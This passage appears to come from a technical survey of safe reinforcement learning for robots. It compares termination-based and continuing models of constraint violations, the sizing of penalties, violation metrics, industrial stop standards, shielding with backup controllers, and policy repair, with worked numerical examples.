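In *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) found that strict termination failed on a harder problem. They trained a four-legged robot, Solo-12, under more than 60 constraints, including limits on motor torque, joint speed and the force of each footstep. An untrained robot nearly always violates at least one, so if any violation cancels all future reward, the robot may never receive a reward to learn from.

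Their solution is to make termination more likely for larger violations. Let cᵢ⁺ be the amount by which the robot exceeds constraint i, and let cᵢᵐᵃˣ be a running average of the largest recent violations of that constraint. The probability of termination at a given step is

δ = maxᵢ pᵢᵐᵃˣ · min(cᵢ⁺/cᵢᵐᵃˣ, 1),

where pᵢᵐᵃˣ is the highest probability the researchers allow for that constraint. They set it to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

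The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ and lets the simulated robot keep moving, rather than drawing a random number to decide whether to stop. Suppose a motor exceeds its torque limit by half the largest recent amount, with pᵐᵃˣ at 0.25. Then δ is 0.125, and each such step leaves 87.5% of the future reward. If the robot corrects the problem after two steps, it keeps 77% of that reward; if it takes ten, it keeps 26%. Under strict termination it would lose all of that reward in both cases, so correcting the problem quickly would make no difference.

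This is in effect a continuing model in which δ replaces the probability of damage at each unsafe step. But δ does not estimate real damage. As the policy improves and the largest violations shrink, the same excess torque produces a higher δ, although the motor is no more likely to break.

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each:

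| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict termination at any violation | 0 | Not applicable |
| Graded termination, with pᵐᵃˣ = 1 for every constraint | 0 | Not applicable |
| N-P3O, an existing type of constrained learning | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

The strict version imitated the method of Sun and colleagues but left out the additional network, so its failure doesn't show that the original would fail. The result is consistent with the earlier results on walking tasks, where termination was essential. Those tasks had one main rule, against falling, and even an untrained robot can obey it for a few steps. With dozens of rules, some of which the robot breaks from the start, strict termination removes nearly all the useful experience.

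They then tested policies on the real robot, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. A policy that received rewards for following speed commands succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version that also treated the speed commands as constraints succeeded in 90.6% and exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time. Most of the difference in success rates came from climbing stairs sideways. The first policy often did not proceed and succeeded in 42.5% of those attempts, compared with 85% for the second.

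These percentages are averages over time, so they don't measure how many attempts would fail if each ended at the first moment of excess torque. The policy makes 50 decisions per second, so 0.5% of a ten-second attempt is 2.5 steps. If every attempt had a few steps with excess torque, they would all fail under this rule, including the successful climbs.

### Penalties and negative rewards

If the agent receives a negative reward at each step and no penalty for termination, it can increase its total reward by violating the safety rule as early as possible. In the lava maze, for example, the reward is −0.1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. An agent that doesn't find the goal ends a full 32-step episode with −3.2, but one that walks into lava after five steps ends with −0.5 if the final reward is zero, or −1.5 if it is −1. Sun and colleagues used a final reward of −10 in the mazes,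 which makes entering the lava worse than wandering for the whole episode, and −1 in their other tasks. They also found that a lower final reward made policies more cautious, with slightly lower costs and slightly lower returns.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculated how large the penalty has to be. In their model an unsafe state is absorbing, and the agent receives −C there at every step, for ever. They also allow for states from which a violation is already inevitable, like those in ReachECO's losing set. Let H be the largest number of steps that can pass between entering such a state and the violation, and let rewards lie between r_min and r_max. In a deterministic environment with discount factor γ, the best policy always chooses safe actions when they are available if

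C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The penalty has to outweigh the most the agent could earn before the violation. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the agent could earn at most 9.6 before the violation, and the per-step penalty C has to exceed 0.11. If H is 100, C has to exceed 1.73, because the penalty starts later and discounting reduces it further. With rewards between −1 and 0 and H = 10, C has to exceed 1.11, so that the unsafe state is worse than the worst ordinary step.

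Their algorithm learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict a few steps ahead, so many of the penalties can occur in its predictions instead of in the environment. They tested it on four simulated walking and running tasks in which a violation, such as a fall, ended the episode. It achieved similar or better returns than several safe-learning methods that did not use such a model, with a fraction of their violations. Larger values of C led to fewer violations but slower learning. With C set to zero, the algorithm learned efficiently but violated the rules more often, so termination by itself was not enough of a deterrent. Many designers guess the penalty, but a later paper, *ROSARL* (2023), also looks for the smallest penalty that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and estimates it during training.

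CaT needs a different precaution because it scales down future rewards after a violation, which helps the agent if those rewards are negative. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses their method, adds a bonus of 0.5 per step and raises any negative total to zero.

The Humanoid bonus has a similar effect. A robot that stands still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 from the bonus alone, and one that falls at step 100 misses about 4,500 of that. The bonus therefore acts as a large penalty for falling, although the environment has no explicit one. Thomas and colleagues removed such bonuses from their tasks so that the reward did not already contain the safety goal. Researchers who compare termination rules need to do the same, or at least report the bonus. Otherwise they may attribute an effect of the reward to the termination rule.

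### Violations per episode and per step

When a violation ends the episode, no episode can have more than one, so the expected number of violations per episode again equals the first-entry probability. A cost limit designed for continuing episodes then no longer constrains the policy. If the episode stops at a cost of 1, even a policy that violates the rule in every episode meets a limit of 25 per episode.

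Ending an episode after a violation also leaves less time for other violations to occur. Suppose a simulator ends an episode when the robot falls, but records a collision and continues. One robot collides every 50 steps and falls at step 100, so it averages two collisions per episode. Another collides every 200 steps and never falls, so it averages five over a full episode of 1,000 steps. The first robot has fewer collisions per episode, although it collides four times as often per step.

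The two ways of counting can also give different results for the violation that ends the episode. For example, a policy called Late might fall in 50% of episodes, always at step 900, because it overworks its motors. A policy called Early might fall in 40% of episodes, always at step 100, because it sets off too fast. An episode without a fall lasts 1,000 steps.

| Measure | Late | Early |
|---|---|---|
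| Average episode length | 950 steps | 640 steps |
| Falls per 1,000 episodes | 500 | 400 |
| Falls per million steps | 526 | 625 |
| Falls per 1,000 episodes if the robot gets up and continues | 500 | 667 |

Early has fewer falls per episode than Late but more per step. The last row assumes that a robot gets up immediately after a fall and then has the same risk of falling as at the start. Early has hundreds of steps left after each fall in which it can fall again, so it falls more than Late when the episodes continue. If episodes end at the first fall, the count per episode leaves out these later falls. If every episode has the same length, falls per episode and falls per step are proportional and rank policies in the same order.

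Ray and colleagues recommend measuring how safely an agent learned by its cost per step over the whole of training. This allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths, although the average over a very long run can hide a dangerous beginning. They also note that multiplying the cost per step by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode. For Early, this is 0.000625 × 640, or 0.4. When violations end episodes, an engineer has to use each policy's own average length, since using 1,000 steps for every policy would give 0.625 for Early.

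An engineer needs the probability of a fall per task if the robot does one task at a time and someone resets it after each fall, or the rate of falls per hour if it has to work for a fixed number of hours. Neither figure is reliable for the finished policy if it was measured during training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark studies report the cost of the final policy, which leaves out violations during training.

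### Policies that have never seen an unsafe state

Ending an episode at a violation saves training, but an agent would need that training to learn to recover. Sun and colleagues call the general problem "limited state visitation". In their illustration, an agent moving at random in a space with lava visits a wide area if it ignores the lava, but only a small region around its starting point if the lava ends the episode. Their network that summarises recent steps is meant to help the policy generalise beyond that region.

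They also describe a task in which this approach fails. The agent starts inside a rectangle of forbidden ground. It has to cross the boundary to complete the task, and the limit allows one crossing. If training ends at every crossing, the agent can never learn how to behave on the other side.

Whether training episodes end at a violation affects what a later test measures. Suppose an engineer trains a Humanoid policy with termination on and turns termination off for testing. After a fall, the neural network still produces motor commands, but training has never adjusted them for a robot on the ground. If the robot gets up after 5% of falls, that is a correct recovery probability for this policy in the simulator, and the right one to use if the policy goes into service unchanged. It doesn't show that the robot can't get up reliably, because a policy trained to do so might succeed after 95%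 of falls.

The four combinations of training and testing measure different things:

| | Test ends at a violation | Test continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Training ended at a violation** | First-entry probability of a policy that has learned only to avoid violations | The same first-entry probability, plus untrained behaviour afterwards |
| **Training continued** | First-entry probability of a policy that has also experienced violations | The same first-entry probability, plus behaviour that training could improve |

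Comparing the columns for a fixed policy shows the effect of the test rule. Comparing the rows shows the effect of the training rule, including its effect on first entry, since an agent that has learned to get up easily may take more risks unless falling is heavily penalized.

Continuing the simulation after a violation does not guarantee useful experience either. In the strict version that Chane-Sane and colleagues tested, the robot kept moving, but its reward was zero for as long as any violation lasted. It was in unsafe states all the time but learned nothing about leaving them. CaT avoids this by keeping part of the reward during a violation. Other designers train a separate recovery policy for unsafe states.

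### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator allows an engineer to change one rule and keep everything else the same, including the random numbers. For a finished policy, she needs only one set of runs if she lets every run continue after a violation and records the step of the first one. She can then calculate the halting model's figures by ignoring everything after that step. If she ended each run at the first violation, she would have no data on what happens afterward.

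A simulated run can show only the consequences its designers included. Safety Gym's dangerous areas are circles on the floor with no physical effect. Its vases are small blocks, and with the default settings each step of contact counts the same whether the robot touches a vase lightly or hits it hard. Ray and colleagues describe the environments as inspired by practical safety problems but "not exact simulations" of them. The robots don't wear out or break, however often they collide. Safety Gym can therefore measure expected unsafe visits but not the probability of damage.

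Simulators calculate contact forces, which an engineer might use to estimate damage, but these numbers need checking. According to Gymnasium, a bug in version 4 of Humanoid made the penalty for strong contact forces always zero. In earlier versions, users reported that the forces themselves were always zero with some releases of the physics software. Researchers could train and compare walking policies in these versions without noticing, because the main reward does not depend on contact forces. Thomas and colleagues removed contact forces from the agent's observations in two of their tasks because the forces were difficult to model.

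In trials on the real Solo-12, Chane-Sane and colleagues set a torque limit of 3 newton-metres to protect the motors. They report the share of time the torque was above this limit, but not motor damage. To convert 0.5% of the time above the limit into a probability of damage, an engineer would need to know how far the torque exceeded the limit, how long each violation lasted, and how much of this the motors can withstand.

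## Robots with low-level controllers

The Solo-12 policy learned to respect a torque limit, but the robot still occasionally exceeded it. A low-level controller can enforce such a limit whatever the policy chooses. It can also cut the power, bring the robot to a controlled stop or hand over to a backup controller. Whether the failure model or the fault model then describes the robot depends on the controller's response and on the robot's body, since an arm, a legged robot and a drone react differently to a loss of power.

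### Stopping the robot

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 keeps the motors powered until they have brought the machine to rest, then cuts the power. Category 2 keeps the motors powered after the machine has stopped.

Cutting the power suits many industrial arms because their brakes engage when they lose power. The arm stops within a short distance and stays there until somebody restarts it, so the halting model describes its movements well. The model leaves out the arm's effect on its surroundings, though. If the arm has trapped a hand against a table, the hand stays trapped. An arm without brakes also sinks under its own weight when the power is cut.

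Legged robots and drones fall when their motors lose power. Suppose a drone comes too close to a wall in 10% of its approaches. If the policy stays in control, the drone gets away with probability 0.9 and starts again, so the earlier formula gives a 1.1% probability of damage. If a safety circuit cuts the motors every time and nine falls in ten break something, the probability is 9%. The halting model gives 10% in both cases. The engineer has to model what happens after the unsafe state here, because the stop itself causes most of the damage.

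A controlled stop takes time and distance. An arm that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared travels another 10 centimetres. If it starts to brake 6 centimetres from an obstacle, it hits it at about 0.6 metres per second, so the model must continue at least until the arm is at rest. After that, the engineer can make the stopped state absorbing if a person has to reset the robot, but a robot that resumes by itself needs transitions from that state back to work. ISO 10218:2025, the safety standard for industrial robots, distinguishes an emergency stop from a protective stop, which interrupts the robot to safeguard people and lets it resume afterwards. A robot may make many protective stops in a shift, and a model that ends at the first one can't show how they affect the robot's work.

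Legged robots and drones need power to stay safe after they stop. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives standing upright and hovering as examples of safe rest states. He adds feedback control to hold the robot in such a state when it is unstable, meaning that a tiny push would topple the robot. Of the three stop categories, only category 2 keeps the motors powered after the stop, which this control requires. A hovering drone's battery still runs down, so the engineer shouldn't treat hovering as an absorbing state and needs to model the landing too.

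### Limiting force and speed

The continuing model is the natural choice for all three robots when a controller limits force or speed and the task goes on. Halving an arm's speed at contact cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, which may make a damaging blow harmless. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also incorporated limits on contact force and pressure from an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Light contact is permissible in applications designed around those limits, so an engineer who counts every touch as a failure is applying a stricter rule than the standard.

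In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) study a robot arm with torque limits of this kind. They maximise the expected return while keeping the expected damage below a set limit throughout learning, because a robot could do a lot of damage before it finds a good policy. Their method predicts how a new torque limit or an updated policy would change the damage.

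Unlike first entry and the probability of damage, expected damage also accounts for severity. Suppose an arm touches an obstacle in 10% of its runs and each touch costs an average of €50 in repairs, or €5 per run. With a lower torque limit, the arm corrects its path more slowly and touches the obstacle in 15% of runs, but the average repair costs only €4, so the cost falls to €0.60 per run. The lower limit looks worse in the halting model because more runs involve a touch.

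A limit can also make recovery harder for legged robots and drones. A legged robot may need a burst of torque to catch itself after a stumble, and a drone may need extra thrust to pull out of a descent. An engineer who changes the limit therefore has to measure the recovery probability again.

### Handing over to a backup controller

A backup controller is most useful if it takes over before the robot enters an unsafe state. Bastani's model predictive shielding allows a learned action only if a backup policy could still keep the robot safe afterwards. The backup policy consists of a recovery policy that drives the robot towards a safe rest state and a second policy that holds it there.

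Before each action, the shield simulates one step of the learned policy and then up to N steps of the backup policy. If the simulated robot reaches the safe rest region without leaving the safe set, the real robot takes the learned action. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action. The learned policy regains control as soon as one of its actions passes the check, so a running robot doesn't have to stop when the backup policy takes over.

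The proof that this works assumes the robot starts in a recoverable state, one from which the backup policy can bring it safely to rest within N steps. A learned action that passes the check leads to another recoverable state by definition. A backup action does too, because it moves the robot one step along a path that ends safely. The robot is therefore always in a recoverable state and never enters an unsafe one, so halting and continuing give the same answer, as they do for a controller that ReachECO has certified. The proof also assumes that the simulation predicts the robot's movements exactly.

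Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole. He trained the learned policy and the recovery policy on runs of 200 steps. Over that length the learned policy was perfectly safe even without a shield. Over 1,000 steps its safety probability was close to zero, while the shielded policy stayed at 100%. A version with no recovery policy was equally safe but barely moved, because it could never leave the rest region. (Bastani defines the safety probability as the proportion of visited states that are safe. A policy that stays safe for its first 200 steps can't score below 20% on that measure over 1,000 steps, so the near-zero value makes more sense as a proportion of whole runs.)

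Real robots meet gusts, friction and errors in their own model. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, add random disturbances with a known distribution. Their shield simulates the backup controller many times and fits a box around the simulated states at each step. It accepts the learned action only if all the boxes lie in the safe set and the last one lies inside the rest region. For n state variables, the number of simulations N has to satisfy

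N ≥ (n log(2eN/n) + log(4/δ)) / ε²,

where ε is the probability that the real state falls outside the box at a given step, and δ is the probability that the sample was misleading.

Li and Bastani used 1,500 simulations in their experiments on systems with four state variables. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives an ε of about 0.16 per step, so over seven steps the errors add up to more than 100% and the guarantee is empty. An ε of 0.001 would take about 80 million simulations. Li and Bastani calculated the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them, which they acknowledge breaks the guarantee. They argue that the controller is much safer in practice than the theory suggests.

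Li and Bastani tested their robust shield in three simulated tasks, one with a cart and pole and two with different kinds of moving particle among obstacles. The shield had a safety probability of 1.0 in all three, while the learned policy alone was often unsafe. The earlier kind of shield, which ignores disturbances, was only slightly better than no shield. In the hardest task, the robust shield lowered the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%. Each experiment had 50 scenarios with three random seeds, and 150 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%. Li and Bastani considered the method too slow for production systems and left tests on real robots to future work.

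Later research has tried to reduce both the computation that shielding requires and its reliance on a known model. Recovery-based shielding (2026), for instance, uses Gaussian processes to model the dynamics. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduce the computation by proving offline where the learned policy is safe and running the shield only elsewhere.

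### Repairing the policy from its interventions

Frequent interventions make a robot slow and jerky, but each one also shows where the policy went wrong. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) use this information to retrain the policy until interventions are rare. Their safety controller looks for a sequence of actions that starts with the policy's action and meets the safety requirement for the next T steps. If it finds none, it searches again without the policy's action. If that search also fails, a violation is inevitable according to the model, and the controller can detect this up to T steps ahead.

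The simplest repair is to run the policy with its safety controller, record what the pair does, train the policy to copy it, and repeat until the controller no longer intervenes. The trouble is that the policy also copies the controller's clumsiness. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1 and a run has H steps. Zhou and colleagues show that interventions add at most

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

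to the expected cost, where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities that a run has at least one, two and three interventions. With H = 100 and probabilities of 10%, 5% and 1%, the three terms are 10, 5 and 49.5, so the rare runs with repeated interventions dominate the bound. The researchers therefore add a second stage, which adjusts the recorded runs to be as close as possible to what the original policy would have done, while keeping them safe.

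They first tried this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and arrive at the top slowly. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average and always arrived too fast. After the copying repair, the average was 89.3 steps. The second stage reduced it to 84.9, with no violations and no interventions.

Their other test is more relevant to the choice between the two models. A simulated car drives round a roundabout and skids on a patch with no friction. It must return to its lane within five seconds of crossing a lane boundary. This is a continuing requirement, with leaving the lane as the unsafe state. Under the original policy, the car skids out of its lane and stays out, so it fails under either model. With the safety controller, the car skids out but returns, so it fails under the halting model and passes under the continuing one.

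| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no skid | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 |
| Original policy | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Original policy with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Copying repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Repair that stays close to the original | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 |

When Zhou and colleagues removed the slippery patch, the policy from the copying repair still steered inwards to compensate for a skid there. It briefly crossed the inner boundary and came back, while the other repaired policy stayed in its lane.

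The safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to find an action, but the car needed a new one every 0.03 seconds. At 8 metres per second, a real car would travel about 3 metres in 0.39 seconds. Repair is attractive partly because the neural network takes only 0.0003 seconds to choose an action. But the evidence that a repaired policy no longer needs the controller is weak. Each round of repair in the driving test used 10 runs, and 10 runs without an intervention are compatible with interventions in up to 26% of runs. The proofs from ReachECO, which came six years later, are much stronger evidence for systems with few variables.

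### Trials on real robots

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, tested a learned backup on hardware. One policy learns the task, and another learns to steer the robot away from danger. A third component, the safety critic, estimates the discounted probability Q of a future violation:

Q = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q′],

where c is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, γ is the discount factor and Q′ is the estimate at the next step. If Q for the proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Despite the method's name, this is a halting model. When c is 1, the factor (1 − c) removes everything that would have come later, and in all the experiments a violation ended the episode. Here too, "recovery" comes before any violation.

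Thananjeyan and colleagues justify halting after a violation because the violation can create work for people. In their example, a robot knocks over a carton of milk while taking it out of a fridge, and somebody has to wipe up and put the carton back before the robot can go on learning. That is a good reason to end a training episode, but a spilled carton is still less serious than a broken arm.

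The hardware was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive and delicate arms. The robot had to use images from an overhead camera to bring the tip of its tool within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The researchers first directed it towards the nearest obstacle to collect examples of violations for the critic. They then trained each algorithm three times. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method, and between 2 and 20 times as high on six simulated tasks.

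This ratio is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. It can rank a policy that rarely succeeds above one that usually does. For example, a policy with 90 successes and 9 violations in 100 attempts scores 9.1, while one with 10 successes, no violations and 90 unfinished attempts scores 11. But Thananjeyan and colleagues report that their method generally succeeded about as often as the others and had fewer violations, so the ratio doesn't seem to be misleading in their case.

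They also found that in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy had failed to avert it. They see this as encouraging, because the robot could call a human supervisor at that point. It also means an engineer who wants fewer violations should probably work on the recovery policy first. She might also use the data collection to fill in the missing row of the continuing model. If the arm already touches obstacles on purpose, under supervision, she can let it continue after some gentle touches and record whether it gets free.

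A recent trial follows the robot past its mistakes, although these are task errors, not safety violations. Gao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *AGM*, use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Such a model can't determine from an image whether the robot has put two or three cubes in a bin. They add a small memory that moves to the next subtask only after a check has confirmed the last one. If a grasp fails, the robot tries again. If it puts an object in the wrong place on a flat surface, it goes back and picks the object up, but it can't recover an object dropped into a bin.

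On a physical robot, the system succeeded in all 50 attempts at picking up an object a given number of times and in 82% of 50 attempts at filling a bin. In simulation it succeeded in 100% and 84% of attempts, compared with 42% and 30% for the base model alone. A simple recovery probability hides the danger that an attempt to recover can itself cause an irreversible error. In the bin task, if the check wrongly rejects a successful drop, the robot adds another cube and can no longer correct the count. Gao and colleagues therefore made the check more lenient for the bin than for the flat surface. For a safety controller, the equivalent error would be an emergency swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there.

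A humanoid robot that falls can recover by standing up again. In *Combining Static and Runtime Methods to Achieve Safe Standing-Up for Humanoid Robots*, Leofante, Vuotto and colleagues (2016) try to make a hand-scripted stand-up routine safer and more stable. They combine reinforcement learning with static analysis of the behaviour before the robot runs and monitoring while it runs.

Tests of a walking robot's stand-up routine would provide some of the probabilities needed to model the robot. Suppose the robot falls in 10% of its runs and 5% of falls damage it. If it is undamaged, it stands up with probability 0.8 and starts again. After a fall, it therefore recovers with probability 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, and lies on the ground undamaged, waiting for help, with probability 0.19. A run ends in damage with probability 0.5% and in a call for help with probability 2.1%. The halting model gives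 a failure probability of 10%, which is correct for falls but of little use for estimating repair bills or how often someone has to pick the robot up.

### The policy alone or the whole robot

An engineer can verify the policy alone or with its controllers, and the results may be opposite. The iCub studies included the hand-written motion layer in the model. Corsi and colleagues checked policies both alone and with a shield that corrects unsafe actions. They trained more than 250 policies to steer a particle past obstacles and selected the five best, none of which collided in 100 random trials. All five still failed verification, because a tool found inputs for which each behaves unsafely. With the shield, none collided.

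| Policy | Collisions without shield | Collisions with shield | Actions overridden | Computing time with full shield | Computing time with guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.33% | 0 | 9.6% | 40.0× | 14.1× |
| 66 | 0.21% | 0 | 5.6% | 32.5× | 13.1× |
| 239 | 0.27% | 0 | 5.3% | 36.3× | 21.5× |
| 251 | 0.41% | 0 | 11.0% | 31.1× | 13.2× |
| 258 | 0.62% | 0 | 10.9% | 35.5× | 13.9× |

The reversal depends partly on the verification tool's strict standard, under which a policy fails if even one input is unsafe. If the engineer allowed a 1% collision rate, all five policies would pass without a shield.

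The last two columns compare computing times with those of the unshielded policy. The guided shield requires about two hours of offline verification per policy, then runs only 29% to 45% of the time. In a second task, robot navigation without a map, Corsi and colleagues saved time by using sampling instead of formal verification to decide where the shield could be off. The shield is the same kind, but the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

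If nobody has fully checked how often a backup controller works, even a small error in the assumed rate can make the calculated failure rate much too low. Suppose a policy enters an unsafe state in 20% of its runs, and an engineer assumes that the backup controller prevents failure in 99% of those runs. She calculates a failure rate of 0.2%, but if the controller works in only 95% of them, the rate is 1%. If the policy entered an unsafe state in only 1% of runs, the controller would need to work in just 80% of them to meet the same 0.2% target. Showing an 80% success rate with 95% confidence takes 14 interventions without a failure, while showing 99% takes about 300.

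The multiplication also assumes that the controller is as reliable in those runs as in any others. If the policy and the controller use the same camera, a smear on the lens can cause errors in both. If this happens in 1% of runs and always causes a failure, the whole robot fails in at least 1% of runs, however well the controller performs with a clean lens. A shared model of the robot's movements causes the same problem, and so does a controller that needs 0.39 seconds in a loop that allows 0.03 seconds.

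Evaluating only the whole robot can also hide a policy's frequent errors. The table's collision figures with the shield are identical, but the shield overrides about twice as many actions for policy 251 as for policy 239. That difference will matter to the engineer if the shield later fails or somebody switches it off to save computing time.

On the other hand, the policy may not be intended to run alone. In Recovery RL, the task policy trains on the results of its proposed actions after the recovery policy has corrected them, so it can learn to rely on those corrections. It would be unfair to reject the robot because the task policy is dangerous without the recovery policy, provided that the recovery policy is always present and works.

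Reporting both figures is sensible, and the engineer can get much of the information for both from the same runs. A robot with a shield behaves exactly like one without until the shield first intervenes. If the shield intervenes before every unsafe state, the proportion of runs with at least one intervention is an upper bound on the policy's own first-entry probability. The engineer can report this bound beside the rate at which the whole robot enters unsafe states or is damaged. The bound may be loose, because a conservative shield also overrides harmless actions. To measure how loose it is, she has to run the policy without the shield, preferably in a simulator.
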